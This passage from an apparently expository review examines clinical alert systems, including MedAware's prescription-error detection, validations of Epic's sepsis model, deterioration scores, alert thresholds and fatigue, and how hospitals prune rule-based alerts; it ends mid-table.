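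The study also evidently drew on the same records as the earlier Boston review, so the two are less independent than they look. MedAware's *Harvard Researchers Find Significant Clinical Impact and Cost Savings* (2019) gives the number of patients as 373,992, which is half of 747,985. Rozenblum told MedCity News that the algorithm had improved since the first study, but with samples of 300, the rise in valid alerts from 75% to 79.7% could easily be due to chance. The newer version also raised more alerts, at 29 per 1,000 patients instead of 21.

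### Errors that only the rules catch

The 68.2% measures what MedAware adds to the rules. What the rules add to MedAware could be small or very large, and the 68.2% would be the same. In the invented example below, 80 of every 100 MedAware alerts are valid and 26 of those duplicate a rule. Only the number of errors found by the rules alone differs:

| Errors detected | Rules find few others | Rules find many others |
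|---|---|---|
| By MedAware only | 54 | 54 |
| By both | 26 | 26 |
| By the rules only | 14 | 974 |
| MedAware's share of all detected errors | 85% | 8% |

In the first case a hospital could almost do without its rules, while in the second MedAware would add only a little to them. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to count how many of the errors caught by the rules MedAware also flagged.

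MedAware probably misses many drug interactions. Leviatan and colleagues do not list them among the four kinds of outlier, and a dangerous combination that physicians often prescribe would not look unusual anyway.

Leviatan and colleagues concede that the software can't flag all errors. They cite published error rates of 2% to 14% of prescriptions, while the software flagged 0.23%. If 2% of Sheba's orders contained an error, the 3,738 flags could cover at most 11% of the roughly 33,000 errors. At 14%, they could cover less than 2%. These are crude estimates of sensitivity, because published error rates include many minor mistakes and the 3,738 flags exclude alerts that appear later in a patient's stay. But they suggest that the alert burden is low partly because the software misses errors.

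Other researchers have measured sensitivity by having pharmacists check the orders. The review *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a system by Corny and colleagues that combines rules with a machine-learning model. The system caught 74% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention, and 74% of its alerts were correct. A similar test of MedAware would be more useful to a hospital than another sample of its alerts.

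### The estimated savings

Rozenblum and colleagues also estimated that the alerts could have prevented harm costing more than $60 per alert, or $1.3 million for the full patient population. The total seems to come from doubling the result for half of the patients:

$60 × 10,668 × 2 = about $1.28 million.

The records cover five years, so this is only about $260,000 a year for the outpatient clinics of two large hospitals. TechTarget reports that the estimate includes the direct cost of treating injuries and of conversations between pharmacists and prescribers. A hospital would still have to subtract the price of the software and allow for alerts that physicians ignore. No physician saw these alerts at the time, and on Segal's ward more than half of the alerts led to no change. But Rozenblum expects the benefit to be larger for inpatients, for whom drug errors are more dangerous.

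### Company ties and later use

Medical Xpress' *Machine learning system makes more alerts for med errors* (2020) notes that Becton Dickinson, a medical equipment company, funded Rozenblum's study. MedCity News reports that MedAware had no part in designing or funding it, but Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, lists Becton Dickinson among the investors in MedAware's $8 million funding round. MedAware paid for part of the study by Leviatan and colleagues, and its chief executive, Gidi Stein, was a co-author. The 2026 account by Bonesteel and colleagues is also not independent of the earlier studies, because its authors include David Bates, who worked on the Boston study, and Eyal Zimlichman, who worked on both Sheba studies.

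The main figures are plausible despite these ties. The ties matter most for the share of valid alerts, which depends on reviewers' judgement. The overlap with the rules is harder to bias because no one has to judge whether a rule fired. None of the three main studies measured whether patients had fewer injuries.

Few hospitals have published results. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 review, describes Segal's study as single-centre, with a restricted population. David Liebovitz of Northwestern University, quoted in Joint Commission's *Journal study evaluates success of automated machine learning system* (2019), cautioned that other populations might need their own models. At a 600-bed Israeli hospital with no earlier decision support, MedAware flagged 1.6% of orders in live use, four times the share on Segal's ward. Local reviewers considered 72% of the alerts relevant.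 In an earlier test there, some false alerts came from errors in matching the hospital's drug list to the software's, a problem similar to the outdated code in Boston's amiodarone rule.

MedAware is still in use. In January 2026, Bonesteel and colleagues described Sheba as a current user. The company received new convertible debt from the investment firm OurCrowd in August 2025, according to Startupim, a website that tracks start-ups. Ballad Health, a hospital group in the Appalachian region of the United States, announced in October 2024 that it had begun using MedAware. According to the publicity, the software let Ballad act on over 70% of the risks it identified, well above the 43% on Segal's ward. An independent study at Ballad could check that figure and count the errors that Ballad's existing rules caught and MedAware missed.

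## Sepsis and deterioration scores: learned alerts that can also overload staff

MedAware flags only a few prescriptions in every thousand. Other learned alerts fire much more often, especially those for patients who are getting worse. The best-known example is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, so an early warning could be very valuable. Epic Systems, whose record system many American hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

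### The first outside test

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of the model in 2021, using 38,455 stays at their own hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The C-statistic was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the usual alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all patients and caught 33% of sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also reports the 33% and 12% figures.

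Physicians had already begun treating many of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic's results differed from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The first version of Epic's tool also used antibiotic orders as an input. A physician who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards may look accurate without giving her any new information.

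### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. The original was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The new one combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

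Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. All four had adjusted the model to their own patients. To compare them fairly, the team chose the threshold at each site that caught 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
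|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic, per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old model's positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%. Even with the new version, most flagged patients did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the best C-statistic of the four sites but a lower predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis occurred in only 1.8% of its visits, compared with 6.4% at Oregon.

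The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it caught about 42% of all cases, although a prediction would have been little use for patients who arrived with sepsis.

Another test, at three hospitals near Boston, suggests that the per-visit figures are too flattering. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version without local adjustment and without showing the scores to staff. They analysed the same 31,951 stays in two ways:

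| | One score per stay | Every hour of every stay |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The per-stay method takes each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores false alarms earlier in the stay. For patients without sepsis, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The hourly method checks each patient's recent scores against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse faces when an alert appears.

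The hourly C-statistic of 0.62 is lower than the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found when they assessed individual scores over 12 hours. The lack of local adjustment may explain part of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the statistic separately for each hour after admission and then averaged it, which excludes any accuracy the model gained by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

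### Choosing a threshold

A hospital can always reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more cases. The right balance depends on how much a true alert helps and how much a false one costs. Let *p* be the probability that the patient will have the event, *B* the benefit of a true alert and *C* the cost of a false one. On average, an alert does more good than harm if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

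Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

If the benefit of a true alert, *B*, is 19 times the harm of a false one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%. *B* must measure the benefit of the alert, not of treating sepsis. A correct alert about a patient the physician is already treating has almost no value, so *B* is smaller when staff are good at spotting sepsis themselves.

The calculation also needs a real probability. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. A hospital would first have to check how often sepsis followed each score among its own patients. The thresholds at the four health systems show that a hospital can't use another hospital's number. Epic recommended 25 as a starting point for the Boston test, but at Michigan even a threshold of 14 caught only 60% of cases.

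Fatigue complicates the choice because *C* is not fixed. The first false alert of a shift costs a nurse a few minutes. If there are many, each one also makes staff a little less likely to respond to the true alerts. Suppose that the few minutes count as 1 unit, a true alert is worth 19, and there are two true alerts per shift. If each additional false alert lowers the chance of a response to them by 5 percentage points, its full cost is

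*C* = 1 + (2 × 0.05 × 19) = 2.9.

The threshold then rises from 5% to 2.9 / (2.9 + 19) = 13%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the loss of response well enough to replace them with real ones. Even so, a hospital that counts only the minutes spent on each false alert will set its threshold too low. It should also count the alerts that staff already get from other systems, since staff must divide their attention between those and alerts from the new score.

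### Events caught and alerts per day

P-WIN, the model for children's intensive care mentioned earlier, shows this trade-off most clearly. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) fitted it to admissions at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from 2014 to 2020. It predicts four kinds of emergency: resuscitation, an unplanned breathing tube, an emergency dose of epinephrine, and connection to a heart-lung machine.

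The team then replayed the records from 2021 and 2022, which covered 60,251 patient-days and 504 emergencies, as if the model had been running. They compared it with the unit's existing rule-based tool and counted an emergency as caught if an alert came in the 24 hours before it. The last column is a rough calculation from their figures:

| | Alerts per patient-day | Emergencies caught | Alerts per emergency caught |
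|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 0.10 | 38% | 31 |
| P-WIN, high threshold | 0.03 | 38% | 9 |
| P-WIN, medium threshold | 0.10 | 66% | 18 |
| P-WIN, low threshold | 0.20 | 80% | 30 |

P-WIN could catch the same share of emergencies as the rules with a third of the alerts, or many more emergencies with the same number of alerts. Its later results in live use were similar.

The table also shows that returns diminish quickly as the threshold is lowered. Moving from the medium to the low threshold adds about 6,000 alerts over the two years and catches about 70 more emergencies, or one for every 86 additional alerts. By the threshold formula, this is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching an emergency is at least 85 times the harm of a false alert. That may well be true for a cardiac arrest in a child, particularly as the low threshold would produce only about ten alerts per 12-hour shift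 across a 100-bed unit. The low threshold would be harder to justify on an adult ward with fewer nurses and less severe events.

Mehta and colleagues also show how much a standard test can underestimate the alert burden. When they tested the model at one chosen moment per admission, 12 hours ahead, it produced 2.4 alerts for each true one at 80% sensitivity. In the replay, with scores every hour, the ratio rose to about 9 when counted by admission and 30 when every alert was counted.

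A more complex model is not always worth the extra effort. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, summarises a study of more than 2 million hospital visits in Denmark that compared a learned model with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which nurses can add up from a patient's vital signs. The learned model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients overall, but 78 more per 10,000 among patients whose NEWS was already high. A hospital might therefore get most of the benefit by using NEWS for everyone and the learned model only for patients who are already unstable.

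### Quiet periods

Epic's model produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, a patient who stayed above it all day would generate 96 alerts. Most hospitals therefore need a quiet period after each alert, during which the system sends no more about that patient. At Duke University's hospitals, a deterioration model updates its scores every 20 minutes but sends at most one page per patient every six hours, or four a day, according to the university's health innovation institute, DIHI. The Philadelphia replay's figure of ten alerts per shift is based on a 12-hour quiet period.

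Quiet periods reduce repetition, which clinicians particularly dislike, but they do not make the alerts more accurate, and they can suppress a true alert. If a false alarm at 8 a.m. starts an eight-hour quiet period, and the patient develops an infection and begins to deteriorate at noon, no alert appears until 4 p.m., even though her score has risen again.

In the Boston test, an eight-hour quiet period reduced the hourly C-statistic from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened because patients who develop sepsis often have early false alarms, which silence later alerts. But part of the drop may come from how the test counted patients. A patient whose alert is on hold presumably counts as unflagged, even though staff were alerted a few hours earlier and may be watching her closely. A hospital could reduce the risk of silencing an important alert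 by letting a sharp rise in the score end the quiet period early.

### Kaiser Permanente's nurses

Some hospitals limit the burden on ward staff by sending alerts to someone else first. Kaiser Permanente, an American insurer and hospital group, did this at 19 hospitals in Northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes the model it used, which estimated every hour each ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care in the next 12 hours. The model raised an alert when the risk reached 8%. By the threshold formula, this implies that the benefit of a true alert was at least 11.5 times the harm of a false one. The model produced about one new alert per day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of deteriorations.

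In an earlier pilot at two other hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on their own screens. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* explains that Kaiser removed the scores from clinicians' screens for the larger programme. Specially trained nurses in a remote office checked the chart of each flagged patient and, if concerned, called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse examined the patient and contacted the physician, who could move the patient to intensive care, change the treatment or arrange a discussion about palliative care. AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) reports that the rapid-response nurse had to act within three hours and did so for more than 90% of alerts.

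This arrangement reduces the work that false alerts create for ward staff, but the hospital group has to pay for it. Kaiser set aside 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses per hospital, exactly enough to keep one on duty at all times if each works a 40-hour week. The remote nurses cost extra, though that expense was spread over 21 hospitals. A single small hospital might not be able to afford the same system. Language models might take over some of the initial chart review, but that would need testing.

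The hospitals started the programme at different times between 2016 and 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare patients who set off an alert with similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started it. With the programme, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% without it. After adjustment for age, illness and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (confidence interval 10% to 22%). The team estimated that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year.

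General improvement in the hospitals could explain some of this, because Kaiser randomised the order of only the first three hospitals and chose the order of the rest for practical reasons. But if care had improved for everyone, patients who never reached the alert threshold should have benefited too, and their death rate hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). This makes the result more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison.

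There are still two reasons for caution. First, the unadjusted drop was implausibly large at some of the hospitals that joined last, such as from 23% to 9% at one, so something other than the alerts probably contributed. Second, the team found no important differences in treatment or in how often staff measured vital signs. Fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care, but that does not explain why fewer died.

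### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health sends its alerts straight to the hospital's rapid-response team, critical-care staff who come to patients on the wards. The alerts use the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. A study of the system, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. The team saw 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, without a significant increase in transfers to intensive care.

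The study covered two large academic centres, six community teaching hospitals and three non-teaching hospitals (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*), so its result is less likely to depend on one unusual institution. But it compares patients before and after the change, so anything else that improved over the same period could also have reduced deaths.

The published figures give some idea of how much other factors contributed to the fall in deaths. The fall from 23.1% to 18.6% is a 24% reduction in the odds of death, or 18% after adjustment for how ill the patients were, so about a quarter of the improvement came from later patients being at lower risk to begin with. The adjusted reduction corresponds to roughly 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, while the rapid-response team saw about 12 more patients per 100. If those additional visits explained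 all of the remaining improvement, more than one in four would have saved a life, which is hard to believe.

The team may also have arrived sooner for patients it would have seen anyway, and the hospitals trained staff and displayed alerts in the record at the same time. Rutgers Health reports that the researchers credit this combination, and Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm" and not from the algorithm alone. The study is good evidence that such a programme can work, but it can't show whether a simpler score with the same team would have done as well.

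### Fast and slow responses to TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a learned alert that prompts clinicians to confirm or reject suspected sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study, published in 2022, of more than 590,000 patient encounters at several hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not, a relative reduction of 18.7% after adjustment.

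That comparison is between quick and slow responses to the alert, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates it at serious risk of bias for this reason. Because both groups had the alert, the comparison does not show what the alert achieved. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients get better care in general, or when an infection is obvious and therefore easier to treat. The bias could partly run the other way, since the sickest patients attract attention quickly and are more likely to die. The result does support what physicians already believed, that prompt treatment goes with better survival.

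The same review describes a before-and-after study of another learned sepsis model that found a 17% relative reduction in deaths. The researchers adjusted for patient mix, season and existing trends to estimate how many patients would have died without the model. This is a better comparison than the one for TREWS, though it still depends on the estimate being right.

### Randomised trials and null results

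The strongest positive result comes from *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), a trial that randomly assigned hospital units at two American health systems to use a score called CONCERN or continue as usual. CONCERN is based mainly on how nurses record their observations. Nurses who are worried about a patient check the patient more often and write more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change. In more than 60,000 hospital stays, the risk of death was about 36% lower with the score, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common. The additional transfers are a plausible explanation for the lower risk of death, which the Kaiser results lack, but an effect this large from a warning score needs confirmation elsewhere.

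Escobar and colleagues cite two other controlled studies with less encouraging results. In a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, alerts shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths or intensive-care admissions. In a study by Bedoya and colleagues, an automated version of NEWS changed neither. Nurses in that study were frustrated by the number of alerts and largely ignored the score.

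A 2026 review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, found similarly mixed results. In a trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues, learned sepsis monitoring shortened hospital stays and reduced deaths. In another by Scott and colleagues, it made no material difference to sepsis outcomes. The review also describes a study by Verma and colleagues in which deaths fell after the system was introduced. But when the researchers compared this change with the change in a control group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

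Some trials measure treatment instead of survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that in a Thai emergency department, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a learned alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. That is an improvement, but the kidney-injury trials show that faster or more frequent treatment doesn't always help patients.

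Researchers can also get closer to a fair comparison without randomising patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients at an academic hospital whose Epic Deterioration Index was just above or just below the alert threshold. These patients were almost equally ill, but only those above the threshold set off an alert. Patients just above it had a risk of escalation in care that was 10.4 percentage points lower. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

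"Escalation" in that study included calls to the rapid-response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. The researchers counted fewer calls as a success, whereas in New Jersey more calls were a sign that the programme was working. Both readings are reasonable, because an alert can either bring the team sooner or lead ward staff to solve the problem without it. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of whether patients benefit, and future trials should count deaths and cardiac arrests separately.

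The better results mostly come from programmes in which someone was clearly responsible for responding to each alert. This fits with Bedoya and colleagues' experience of an alert that nobody acted on, but it does not prove that routing matters more than accuracy, since no study here compared two ways of routing the same score.

### How learned alerts go out of date

A learned model reflects the patients and habits in its training records, and its performance can drift when either changes. Covid-19 provided an abrupt example. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the original Epic model around each health system's first Covid-19 case:

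| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, which may explain the extra alerts. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model was wrong more often. Even correct alerts may have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis and many of these patients had a virus.

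The checks that would have caught the faulty amiodarone reminder in Boston would have found nothing to repair here, because no code had changed and no rule had broken. A hospital can monitor the number of alerts from both rules and learned models, but with a learned model it also has to check regularly whether the alerts still predict the event. If they don't, it may need to choose a new threshold or refit the model.

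Successful treatment makes this check harder. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of results would deteriorate without help. The model flags them, staff treat them early, and only 20 deteriorate. In the records, the 20 prevented cases look like false alarms. If the hospital refits the model to these records, it will estimate the risk at 20% instead of 40%. If the alert threshold is 25%, the model will stop flagging these patients, staff will no longer treat them early, and 40 of every 100 will deteriorate again.

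Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a clinician to have ordered both antibiotics and a test for infection. If an alert prompts a physician to order them for a patient with failing organs, the patient may meet the definition because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the newer model's accuracy in their study. They think the effect was small, because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the change and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

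The cleanest solution is to run a model silently for a while, as the Boston hospitals did, so that it can't influence care. But switching off an alert for a test is difficult once staff depend on it, which is why the four health systems could not test both versions silently. A hospital that introduces a model ward by ward, in random order, at least has a period when some patients have alerts and others don't.

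### FDA guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates some learned alerts as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under FDA guidance revised in January 2026, software for time-critical decisions generally doesn't qualify, because staff would have no time for such a review. Staff also can't review reasoning that the software doesn't show, even when they have time. A sepsis alert based on a hidden score would usually count as a medical device, while a drug-interaction rule that shows its reasons usually would not. The guidance is not legally binding, but it indicates which products the FDA expects companies to submit for review.

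## Pruning rule-based alerts by hand and with machine learning

Hospitals can also use their stored records to remove alerts. Each time a rule fires, the system logs what the user did next, so a hospital can see which alerts staff dismiss and for which patients. A committee can use these logs to switch off or narrow rules, or a model can learn to predict which alerts staff will dismiss so the system can suppress them. Either method may remove a warning that staff should have followed.

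### What a committee can agree on

The American Medical Informatics Association advises hospitals to set up a working group of physicians, nurses and pharmacists to track override rates and decide which alerts to edit or delete (AMIA's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts*). It also advises showing drug interaction alerts only for severe risks. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, a review of one hospital's logs, recommended refining 14 alerts and turning off four, which would remove 32% of the irrelevant alerts.

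Agreeing on which alerts to drop is harder. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) showed 18 physicians and six pharmacists the 24 drug interaction alerts that accounted for 72% of one hospital's interaction overrides. Most respondents wanted fewer alerts, but no more than 13 of them considered any one alert safe to turn off for the whole hospital. Departments differed in what their physicians knew and in which blood tests they ran routinely, so an alert that was useless on one ward could matter on another.

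Some of the reasons for turning alerts off were also doubtful. A common one was that the interaction was well known, but McDonald's first trial of reminders found that physicians often overlook things they know.

For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital, including seven who request, approve or build alerts. Committee members described a culture in which "over alerting is better than under alerting", partly because they feared an accident or a citation from inspectors. Changing an alert could take months as the change passed from one committee to another, and staff had little time to review alerts already in use. A member of the technical team considered an alert very good if users accepted it 20% of the time.

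### Replacing a Covid-19 alert in Rochester

A hospital can also keep a check but stop interrupting clinicians with it. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes how the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York State did this with its most frequent interruptive alert. The alert appeared when a clinician opened the chart of a patient with possible Covid-19 symptoms, and it prompted the clinician to take infection precautions such as isolation.

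The first two changes went badly. In October 2022 the team added a button for staff who were not caring for the patient. It closed the alert without suppressing it, so the alert came back the next time they opened the chart, and the weekly alert count rose. In February 2023 the team required two symptoms instead of one. This reduced alerts, but the share of symptomatic inpatients with precautions ordered fell from 23% to 14%.

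In March the team removed the alert from the hospitals' emergency departments and wards and built the check into the Covid-19 test order. If a clinician marked the patient as symptomatic and nobody had ordered precautions, the system automatically added them to the test order.

| | Original alert | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 alerts per week | 8,206 | 1,449 |
| Alerts per patient encounter | 0.36 | 0.07 |
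| Symptomatic inpatients with precautions ordered | 23% | 61% |
| Average timing of the precautions order | 19.7 minutes after the test order | 1.3 minutes before it |

The remaining alerts presumably came from outpatient clinics, where the hospital kept the interruptive version.

The team checked for missed cases and found that 39% of symptomatic inpatients still had no precautions ordered. The true share may be higher because the team identified symptomatic patients from test orders, which also trigger the new check. If a patient had symptoms but nobody ordered a test, the old alert could have caught the problem, but the new check could not, and the figures would not include that patient. Changes in the pandemic may also have affected how staff ordered tests.

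The new version probably worked because it did the task for the clinician. A display that only gives information can be much less effective than an interruption. EMJ, a medical publisher, reports that in a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, pop-ups about suicide risk prompted more face-to-face assessments than an icon in the patient list did.

Hospitals can also have a pharmacist screen the alerts first, as LDS Hospital did in the 1970s. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study in which pharmacist screening raised the positive predictive value from 20.1% to 71%.

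The best evidence that pruning by hand helps patients comes from the randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Staff gave fewer high-risk drug combinations once the system warned only about those combinations. *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2024) reports that staff also monitored patients better when such a combination was unavoidable, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

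### How Vanderbilt turned dismissals into suggestions

Committees can consider only a few possible exceptions to each rule. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tried to find exceptions automatically. They used Vanderbilt's logs from 2019 and 2020, in which 139 alerts fired 2,991,823 times and staff accepted 12.3% of the firings. For each firing, the team collected 2,689 facts that were available before the alert appeared, such as the patient's diagnoses, the ward and the user's profession.

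The researchers first fitted models to predict whether a user would accept an alert. The best model had a C-statistic of 0.919 and classified 91.2% of the alerts correctly, although predicting a dismissal every time would have been correct for about 88%. The model identified only 44% of the alerts that users accepted.

The team then used three programs to turn the patterns into short rules. One of them, Anchor, takes a single prediction and searches for a few facts that are enough to produce it, whatever the patient's other details. In the team's example, the result is:

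- IF the patient is in hospice care
- THEN the user is unlikely to accept a breast-cancer screening alert.

The corresponding suggestion is to stop showing that alert for hospice patients. This is an ordinary exclusion that a committee can read and add to the existing rule, so the hospital doesn't need to run the model during care.

Some patterns will arise by chance, so the team kept a suggestion only if users had dismissed more than 98% of the alerts it would remove. They also estimated how likely it was that the true acceptance rate was very low, using

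acceptance rate ~ Beta(1 + alerts accepted, 1 + alerts dismissed).

The estimate of the true acceptance rate is a probability distribution that narrows as evidence accumulates. If hospice patients set off 1,000 screening alerts and users accepted 16, there is a 78% chance the true rate is at most 2%. With only ten alerts, all dismissed, the chance would be just 20%. The team required a chance above 50%, so a handful of dismissals was not enough.

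### What the suggestions would have removed

This process left 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that Vanderbilt's staff had made themselves, and clinicians approved another 20 in interviews. The team counted these 96, about one in 18, as helpful. Together they would have removed 278,807 alerts, 9.3% of the total.

Two alerts account for 92% of that reduction:

| Alert | Times fired | Would have been removed |
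|---|---|---|
| Patient in transit and not yet marked as in bed | 398,556 | 138,592 (35%) |
| Home medications still need a decision at admission | 625,525 | 117,519 (19%) |
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller during pregnancy | 2,196 | 462 (21%) |
| Warfarin dosing advice | 1,422 | 375 (26%) |

The painkiller alert kept firing on the postpartum ward, where the patients had already given birth. The warfarin alert, which helps physicians choose a first dose, also appeared at clinic visits for patients who had been taking the drug for some time. Adding exceptions for these cases clearly improves the alerts, though it makes little difference to the total number of alerts.

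Staff had already worked out most of the helpful suggestions themselves, but the method might have found them sooner, since staff had made only 62% of the helpful changes by 2021. Liu and colleagues also argue that other hospitals could gain more, because Vanderbilt had spent six months in 2020 refining its alerts with 28 clinicians.

Clinicians rejected some suggestions to hide alerts that staff rarely accepted, because they thought the staff needed training. One suggestion was to hide an alert about suicidal patients from users who had logged in under a psychiatric consultation department. Another was to hide a reminder to record children's weights at a hospital that mainly treated adults.

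A third suggestion would have hidden a reminder to offer naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, when a patient at risk of an overdose was getting a prescription refilled. The committee was divided and kept the reminder because of a state law. The 9.3% still appears to include about 9,000 naloxone reminders.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's own news report, *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), says the suggestions would cut pop-ups "while maintaining patient safety". The study can't support the safety claim because it used old records and did not measure patient outcomes.

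### A filter that hid vaccine reminders in New York

Hospitals can also use a model to select in advance which individual alerts to hide, without producing a rule that anyone can check. NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, tried this in 2019 with a reminder about the shingles vaccine in primary care. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, which was fitted to past responses, retrained every day, and set to hide roughly the half of reminders that clinicians were least likely to respond to. The model never hid a reminder at a patient's first primary care visit.

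The team switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks:

| Weekly average | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Reminders that clinicians responded to | 1,162 | 1,118 |
| Vaccines ordered | 331 | 326 |

Reminders fell by 42% and vaccine orders hardly changed. This is encouraging, but with only three weeks of each, the pilot could easily have missed a 10% drop in orders.

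The model gave the most weight to the clinician's own history of responding to the reminder. A clinician who habitually ignored it would therefore see it less often, even if her patients needed the vaccine just as much. Hiding it from her would barely affect the number of orders, because she was not ordering the vaccine anyway. So although stable orders show that the filter did little immediate damage, the hidden reminders may still have had value.

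### How a filter learns from mistakes

Suppose that a hospital's rules produce 1,000 alerts. Physicians follow 100 of them, all valid, and override 900. Reviewers later judge that 90 of the overrides were wrong. A filter that predicts physicians' responses perfectly would treat the alerts as follows:

| Type of alert | Number | Filter trained on responses | Filter trained on reviewers' judgements |
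|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, followed | 100 | Shows | Shows |
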